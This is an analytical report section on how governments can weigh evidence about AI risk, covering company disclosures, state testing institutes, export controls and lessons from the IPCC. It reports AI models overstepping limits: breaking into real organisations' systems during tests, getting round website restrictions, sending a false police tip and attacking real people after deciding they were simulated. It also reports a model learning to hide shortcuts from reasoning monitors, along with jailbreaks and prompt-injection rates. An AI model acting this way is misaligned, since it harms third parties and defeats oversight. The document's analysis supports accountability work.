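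Giving evaluators better access has not let readers see more. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It could also freely publish its main conclusions, along with a list of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

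Anthropic's reason is fair. If publishing a training method would help rivals build more dangerous systems sooner, secrecy may make everyone safer. Secrecy would also protect Anthropic's profits, and no outsider can tell how much each motive mattered. Both METR's researchers and Anthropic's own were quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence. That makes the redactions a more serious problem, because another group of experts might have read the same material differently.

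Anthropic's answer in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is to give evaluators access like an employee's and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. A government then has to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is better than having to trust the developer's. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. She seems right about standards, which have to work for companies and evaluators who have never met. But when a government has to make a decision next month, a credible judgement that outsiders cannot inspect is still much more useful than none.

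This kind of evidence also depends on companies agreeing to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents inside four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). METR found no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, other than any the report identifies. That reflects well on these four companies, but a government cannot use it to judge companies that did not take part.

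### Incidents that came to light late

A company can only report what it has noticed. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face's systems during testing, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The models were doing a standard hacking exercise, and a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

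Once OpenAI had admitted a problem, silence from Anthropic, its closest rival, would have started to look like concealment, which fits the pattern Grossman and Milgrom described. But Anthropic apparently did not know it had anything to disclose before OpenAI spoke up.

Anthropic's first search for incidents was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic missed a batch of records and found them in August, while gathering files for METR. Those records revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The fourth break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it because an outsider was due to see the files.

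A month later Anthropic reported a milder kind of misbehaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms on live websites and worked around restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds that US government agencies ran some of the sites, and describes the impact as minimal. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

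In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was slight, but the delay occurred even though Anthropic had the logs, the staff and a strong interest in finding such incidents.

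Companies can also give lawmakers a flawed explanation of an incident. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were no evidence of misaligned goals. According to Calvin, the company later backed away from this claim, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The explanation had some merit, since Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But although a faulty setup explains how the model could reach real systems, it does not explain why the model continued after reaching them.

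An official looking for a neutral record might have found *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September in the OECD's incident database. Its AI-generated summary gives three organisations, dates from April to July, and misconfigured test environments as the cause. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. The entry matched what Anthropic had disclosed by 1 September, and the OECD could hardly have known more. Anthropic published a fourth case eight days later.

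### How much companies publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from their training data to the effects of their models after release. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

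The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change, because the researchers introduced harder questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Comparing companies within the same year is more reliable. Trade secrets alone can't explain why one firm scores 14 when another can score 95.

The index counts disclosures and does not check whether they are true or whether they concern the worst dangers. A company could publish a lot about its energy use and nothing about a failed test. A government might use the score to decide which companies to question first, but the score is weak evidence of whose model is safer.

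### Sponsored trials in medicine

Medicine has a much longer record of companies testing their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

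Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap between sponsored studies and the others. The sponsored studies did as well on the usual checklist for trial quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. That leaves subtler causes, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival or failing to publish a disappointing trial. A company might also sponsor trials mainly of products it already has good reason to believe in, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

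*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) provides more direct evidence about unpublished trials. It draws on the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The regulator had judged 38 trials positive, and the companies or their researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in print and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%.

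Turner and colleagues could measure the distortion in the published results of drug trials only because companies had to register their trials with the regulator before seeing the results, which gave the regulator a complete list. Most governments have no such list for AI models.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. A trial is designed to answer an agreed question and takes years, while AI companies run thousands of quick tests with no common standard, so they have more results to choose from when they report. But anyone can retest a model once it is on sale, and a company that hides an obvious flaw may be exposed within days. The evidence from medicine is therefore a better guide to AI tests that outsiders cannot repeat, such as those on unreleased models or models with their safeguards removed.

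### What the law requires companies to disclose

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and keep a technical file describing their evaluation methods and results. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

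Most of this goes only to the AI Office. The public gets a summary of the data used in training. Companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice (2025) send the Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risks. The governments of Kenya and Peru, for example, have no right to see what is unpublished.

In the United States the main duties come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to do the following:

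- publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

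Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

These laws address some of the ways information is lost between a company's tests and a minister. California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to disclose their thresholds and forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the companies still choose the tests and the thresholds, and the law doesn't require them to list every test they ran. Jackson and colleagues add that the EU's code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and that experts disagree about which methods qualify.

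California's definition of an incident also leaves out many small failures. It covers events such as a death caused by loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. A false tip in a police spam folder would almost certainly not qualify. A state that wants early warning from small failures, as aviation regulators get from near misses, will have to ask companies to report them separately.

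### Where companies are the best source

None of this makes system cards worthless, because some of what companies publish could have come from nobody else.

For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run that went wrong. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating, so they try not to penalise what it writes there, in case it learns to hide the cheating instead. In this run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which might have looked like success, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

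An outside tester with access only to the finished model would probably have missed this change, because detecting it requires records from the training run. The finding is also embarrassing for Google, both because it describes a mistake and because it is evidence that a common safety check can fail without anyone noticing. Governments that rely on reading models' reasoning have a reason to be more careful.

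Anthropic's August report contains similar admissions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had given unmonitored agents access to sensitive resources. No rival had exposed any of this.

Bad news of this kind deserves more weight than good news from the same company. A company has little reason to invent a failure, so an official can usually take an admission at face value, but a clean result is only as informative as the list of tests behind it. However, a company that admits some failures may still have left out others, and a few admissions can make readers much more trusting of the rest of a report. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for disclosing what it did not have to, provided it is "not silently omitting the worst of it".

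## Government testing institutes and the pull of national interest

A government that tests AI models itself does not have to wait for a company to admit a failure. Britain and the United States announced institutes to do this in November 2023, and several other countries followed. But the testers work for ministers, who often want their own country's AI industry to lead.

### How an institute gets hold of a model

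The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its director is Henry de Zoete, and the minister for AI is Kanishka Narayan. The institute has no legal power to demand a model. Leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

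A developer usually gives the institute's staff access to a model some days or weeks before launch. The staff measure what it can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to break its safeguards. The developer gets the results while it can still make changes, and the public learns some of them later. By late 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in this and other ways. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's first public overview was "not intended to make policy recommendations", a restraint people also expect of assessment bodies.

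The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Companies also give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. Its predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to reviews before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

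In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US officials early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The offer is generous, but it would make the testers partly dependent on the company whose models they are testing.

Britain's institute is much better funded. It had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, whereas Congress allotted up to $10 million to CAISI's predecessor for 2024. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks UK AISI has more capacity overall, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

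In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, gave it a criminal misuse team, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept the voluntary testing but also told the center to assess the AI of America's adversaries and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. A tester that has to defend American companies against foreign rules has a reason to find American models safe. Neither government needed a new law to make these changes, and a later minister could redirect either institute just as easily.

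### What state testers can find

Early access matters most for models that few people can use. Anthropic gave its Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking, only to selected partners, so most academics could not have repeated UK AISI's tests of them. In April 2026 the institute reported that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

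An institute that tests successive models can also measure how they change. The UK government reported that staff at its testing institute needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, although every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening in its pre-release tests.

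The institute's most awkward finding concerns a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Such attacks reach their victims through software they already trust. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

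Järviniemi and his co-authors recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic at first told Congress that similar break-ins during its own tests were not evidence of misaligned goals. A state institute therefore reached a less comfortable conclusion than the company had, as a government would hope. UK AISI had its own reason to blame the model, since the alternative was to blame its own test setup, but it published its experiments, so readers can judge them.

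### An American evaluation of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. It found that:

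- the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best
- one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for a similar level of performance
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted to divert them from their task
- the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for the American models
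- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives

The figures are probably sound, even though they come from a government assessing a rival's product. Chinese laboratories can download DeepSeek's models and rerun the public tests, and they would have been eager to expose a false result.

A government that reports true results selectively is harder to catch than one that reports false results. CAISI chose the American model for its cost comparison, and one cheap model does not show that American models are cheaper in general. NIST reported how often the models repeated Chinese party narratives but gave no matching count for American narratives. An institute in Beijing would presumably have counted the American narratives and not the Chinese ones. Outsiders also cannot rerun the private benchmarks.

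Choices like these could produce a difference of 20% or 35%, but hardly one as large as 94% against 8%. CAISI had also used DeepSeek's most secure model for that last comparison, which worked in DeepSeek's favour. A government that wants an AI agent for its tax office should take the security findings seriously and work out the costs for itself.

A government can ignore the conclusions that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew from CAISI's test results. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had compared American models with those of one Chinese company and did not test French or Korean ones. American AI is also foreign to most of the world's governments, so his warning would apply to their use of it too.

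### Two models disabled worldwide

In June 2026, those governments learned how relying on foreign AI could affect them. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

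According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It later reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

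Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time that the Commerce Department had not published the order or its reasons. Some people suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. That is possible, but DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only target.

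According to lawyers who later described the letter, its grounds included an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought this worry had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. They knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world.

An official in another country who wanted to know whether Washington was right had three separate questions to settle.

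| Question | Evidence in June 2026 | Could another government check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Could people bypass Fable 5's safeguards? | Anthropic accepted that narrow bypasses existed, and UK AISI had found one of its own | Britain had done so before the ban |
| Did Amazon's method help attackers more than weaker models would? | Anthropic's own comparison with other models | Only with Amazon's report, and not on Fable 5 while it was offline |
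| Would foreign military intelligence get hold of the models? | The Commerce Department's unpublished judgement | No |

Britain was in the best position. On 9 June Xander Davies of UK AISI posted that his team had needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to give malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that after two more days the team could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task. British officials therefore knew first-hand that the safeguards could fail, but not whether the failure Amazon had found justified a worldwide ban. After 12 June they could no longer test the model to find out.

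A ministry in Ottawa or The Hague had much less information: Anthropic's account, press reports and very little from Washington. *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) discussed the shutdown alongside the UN AI Panel's warning that most nations depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

Better information did not give Britain more influence. Downing Street reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, though the British government denied having asked. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts. The ban had shut out people using the models to defend allied countries' computer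 systems.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, citing his department's new evaluation of the risks. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government may have found a real weakness that the company then fixed, or it may have overreacted and the filter allowed it to back down without embarrassment.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified switching the models off. But Anthropic's announcement gave the government's test results in one sentence, without figures, so the governments that had lost access could not tell from it which account was true.

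### Britain loses early access and regains it

In September 2026, British testers lost early access to some American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US officials had tested them. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

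Another, better reason was that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is most dangerous to those who have not yet fixed them. Most governments would protect their own networks first, but while the US did so, its closest ally would have learned about a new model at the same time as everyone else.

The administration dropped its request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

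An institute in this position might hesitate to publish anything that embarrasses the companies or their government. There is little sign of that so far, since Davies announced his jailbreak of Fable 5 on the day of its release. But outsiders see only the criticism the institute chooses to publish, so they cannot be sure it isn't withholding any.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain could pass such a law for models sold there. This would compel a reluctant company that wanted British customers, but it would not help if the company stayed out of Britain or the US government forbade the export.

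### A network of institutes and a European panel

States can make test results less tied to one country's interests by testing together. In San Francisco in November 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of institutes. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST. Britain has also agreed separately with Australia's institute to share research findings.

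If institutes in London, Tokyo and Nairobi ran the same test on the same model, they could expose both honest mistakes and national bias. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that the Carnegie and Oxford researchers who proposed a division of labour for the UN in 2024 considered a network of such institutes as a possible host for international assessments of extreme risk. They found no obvious candidate for host, but thought the institutes could play an important role in mediating industry's contributions.

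However, the network can share only what its members have. An agreement on methods would not have given testers in London access to Mythos 5.1 in September. China was not a founding member, so Chinese officials have little reason to accept a joint result. If most members depend on American companies for access to models, their agreement about an American model is weaker evidence than it seems.

The EU's approach relies less on goodwill. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then demand documents or access to the model, and appoint panel members to evaluate it.

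On paper, this makes the panel more independent of companies than UK AISI or CAISI, and no single country's minister runs it. But the Commission chooses the experts and decides how to act on their alerts, and its job also includes promoting European AI firms. The panel advises the EU, and the Act gives a ministry in Nairobi no right to see what the panel learns in confidence.

Legal powers are also of limited use when a model is not on the European market. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to its partners, but ENISA had no access to it. ENISA lacks the AI Office's powers, so this case did not test the AI Act. It does suggest how long Europeans may wait for a model that an American company, or its government, would rather keep in the United States.

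### Whom the testers answer to

Defenders of national institutes reasonably reply that these institutes are democratically accountable. If UK AISI makes a serious mistake, Parliament can question the minister and voters can remove the government, whereas nobody can vote out a member of an international panel. British taxpayers also pay the institute to look for threats to Britain, so what foreigners call national bias may be part of its job.

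The argument for accountability to voters is right about decisions. Citizens should be able to remove the people who decide whether to ban a model or accept its risks, and no expert panel should take that power from them. This is also a reason for every state that can afford a testing institute to have one, but it is a poor reason to rely on another state's, because Canadians and Kenyans cannot vote against the US government.

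Findings need a different kind of accountability: other people must be able to check them. Anyone can read the experiments UK AISI published on Mythos 5 and look for errors, but neither voters nor foreigners can see CAISI's private benchmarks. An international body could do well by this standard without facing an election if it explained its evidence and reasoning. Otherwise it would be worse than a national institute, because nobody could check its work or remove it.

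In June 2026 accountability worked badly even for Americans, who could not judge the order because the government had published neither its text nor its reasons. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and reversed the suspension at their own discretion, without statutory process. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but a US court could decide whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue it without determining whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

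## How the IPCC works and how far it is a model for AI

Governments have tried harder on climate change than on any other subject to agree on the facts before arguing about what to do. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN AI Panel with the IPCC for this reason. The comparison can mislead because the IPCC's members are governments. Scientists write its reports, but governments commission them and decide whether to accept them.

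When the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, the governments that asked for the science already expected to negotiate over it. The IPCC's mandate included "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate", according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), which seeks lessons for a panel on drug-resistant infections.

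### How a report gets written

The IPCC's 195 member governments meet in plenary as "the Panel". They elect a Bureau of climate experts from every region to run each assessment cycle, with 31 members for the Fifth Assessment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Three working groups assess the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit emissions (mitigation). Each group produces a volume with its own Summary for Policymakers, and a Synthesis Report combines the three.

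The procedures of the IPCC (2013) take each volume through six steps.

1. **Scoping.** Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate experts, who draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to commission the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget.
2. **Choice of authors.** Governments and observer organisations propose names. The working group's part of the Bureau chooses from these lists and can add other experts known for their publications. It has to balance scientific views, regions and gender, and mix newcomers with experienced authors.
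3. **First draft.** The authors write chapters, mostly from peer-reviewed research, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
4. **Second draft.** Experts comment again, and this time governments do too. Each government sends a single combined set of comments.
5. **Final draft.** The authors revise the chapters and the summary, with two to four review editors for each chapter. Governments send a last round of written comments on the summary.
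6. **Approval.** Governments meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. They then accept the full volume without debating its wording.

Authors have to reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes their replies (IPCC, 2024). A reader who suspects that the authors ignored an objection can look up their reply.

Governments approve the summary by agreeing on each sentence, but they only accept the full volume. The IPCC (2024) defines acceptance to mean that they consider the volume comprehensive, objective and balanced, and its cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. However, if the approved summary no longer matches a chapter, the authors may have to adjust the chapter, and they must list any such changes in writing.

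*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Sixth Assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, and produced about 8,000 pages. By the IPCC's count, reviewers sent roughly 200,000 comments on the three main volumes. The 234 authors counted by Ho and colleagues wrote only the volume on physical science, which drew about 78,000 comments, or more than 300 per author. For the 40 members of the UN AI Panel, 200,000 comments would mean 5,000 each.

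### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to state how sure they are. A confidence rating, from very low to very high, reflects how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. A likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities: "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. Authors use likelihood terms only when they have grounds for estimating a probability.

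The Sixth Assessment used both scales when it estimated how far the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (high confidence). "Likely" means an estimated chance of at least two in three that the true figure lies in that range. "High confidence" means that several kinds of evidence, including physical theory, temperature records and ancient climates, support the range.

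The report also gave a wider range, 2°C to 5°C, which it called very likely. It expressed high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. An official planning sea defences can learn from this both that warming above 5°C is improbable and how sure scientists are of that limit.

Governments sometimes argue about these labels. In April 2014, they met in Berlin to approve the Fifth Assessment's mitigation summary. The draft stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 billion of 2,000 billion tonnes, had occurred in the previous 40 years. China asked how confidence could be high when the same paragraph called emissions from forests and land use very uncertain. An author replied that the rating applied to the general claim, not the amounts. The meeting agreed to drop the amounts and write "about half". China's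 objection was reasonable, and the new sentence is easier to defend.

### What governments deleted in Berlin

Other changes at the Berlin meeting had little to do with accuracy. The authors had shown how emissions had grown in four income groups of countries, because they found income to be the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some developing countries in the middle- and high-income groups objected. They were about to negotiate a new climate agreement and feared that these figures would draw attention away from rich countries' past emissions.

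A smaller group argued about this for three days. The authors proposed removing the word "income" from everything but a footnote, and several countries still refused. The governments then deleted every figure in that section that used the income groups, another that showed emissions by region, and the related text. One country wanted at least to refer readers to the chapters that contained the material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and the governments deleted those references too.

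The section on international cooperation lost even more. Stavins, a Harvard economist who had shared primary responsibility for drafting it, complained in a letter to the working group's co-chairs, which he published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). Governments took up the section at about ten on the final Friday night and gave a small group two hours to agree on it. Several members of the group were their countries' negotiators in the UN climate talks. By about three in the morning, the group had deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples.

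Stavins blamed the procedure, not the delegates, who were doing their jobs. In his view, the process "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". He had an interest in the matter because the deleted text was his, but the co-chairs did not dispute the main facts. Their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), confirmed that parts of the text had been removed because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings. The co-chairs added that the authors had agreed to the final version and that it was still scientifically credible.

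The chapters and the Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments do not approve line by line, still contained all the deleted material, both the income groups and the findings on international cooperation. Stavins urged people to read those instead of the Summary for Policymakers. But that summary is the most visible part of the report, as the Center for American Progress observed when it compared the approved text with a leaked draft.

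The rules therefore protect the summary better against false statements than against omissions. Authors can veto any wording they consider inaccurate, according to Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?*, but they cannot stop governments from removing a true sentence. A minister can usually trust what the summary contains, but a subject may be missing only because one country objected.

Mach and colleagues (2016) found that government review and approval lengthened all eight summaries from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Extra words may clarify a finding or weaken it, so length alone does not show whether governments improved the text. The changes made in Berlin did some of both. Saudi Arabia and its allies disliked a sentence that blamed fossil fuels for 80% of recent growth in emissions, and wanted it to cover four decades and more kinds of emissions. Readers lost little in the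 compromise, which gave a figure of about 78% for the four decades and a similar one for the most recent decade.

Governments can also influence a report long before the final week. When they agreed the outlines for the Seventh Assessment, some delegations pushed to weaken or remove scientific terms that the IPCC had previously accepted, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) argues that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report, and tests this using governments' comments on the Sixth Assessment's mitigation summary. Dropping line-by-line approval would remove the most visible way for governments to influence an AI panel, but they could still influence it through the outline and perhaps the choice of authors.

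### Climate agreements and the glacier error

In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*. Two years later governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for rich countries. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment came out shortly before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Bommasani sees a close tie between the IPCC's reports and these agreements.

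The timing of the reports is weak evidence of their influence, because governments had planned them to inform the negotiations. The behaviour of negotiators is better evidence. According to Buck and colleagues, countries at the climate talks do not usually dispute the account of the science they approved in the IPCC's summaries. The talks run on consensus, so a country that disputed the basic facts could delay them considerably.

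Agreement on the facts did not bring emissions down. The Berlin summary reported that they grew by 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2010, up from 1.3% a year over the previous three decades. An AI panel that worked as well as the IPCC would give negotiators an agreed set of facts but could not make them act.

The IPCC's best-known mistake is in the 2007 volume on impacts, which gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Himalayan glaciers are too thick to melt that quickly. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the error remained, and the IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

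The glacier claim was in a chapter but not in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments did not examine it line by line. Two rounds of expert review should have caught the mistake, but failed because the authors used a weak source and did not follow up the reviewers' doubts. The calibrated language made the mistake worse, since describing the likelihood as "very high" made a guess look like a calculation. An AI panel has to rely much more on company reports and papers without peer review, so it runs this risk far more often.

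After public criticism of this and other inaccuracies, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process was successful overall, but it criticised how the IPCC was managed, how it chose participants and how it responded to crises. The working groups also described uncertainty in different ways, and some statements were given high confidence despite little evidence.

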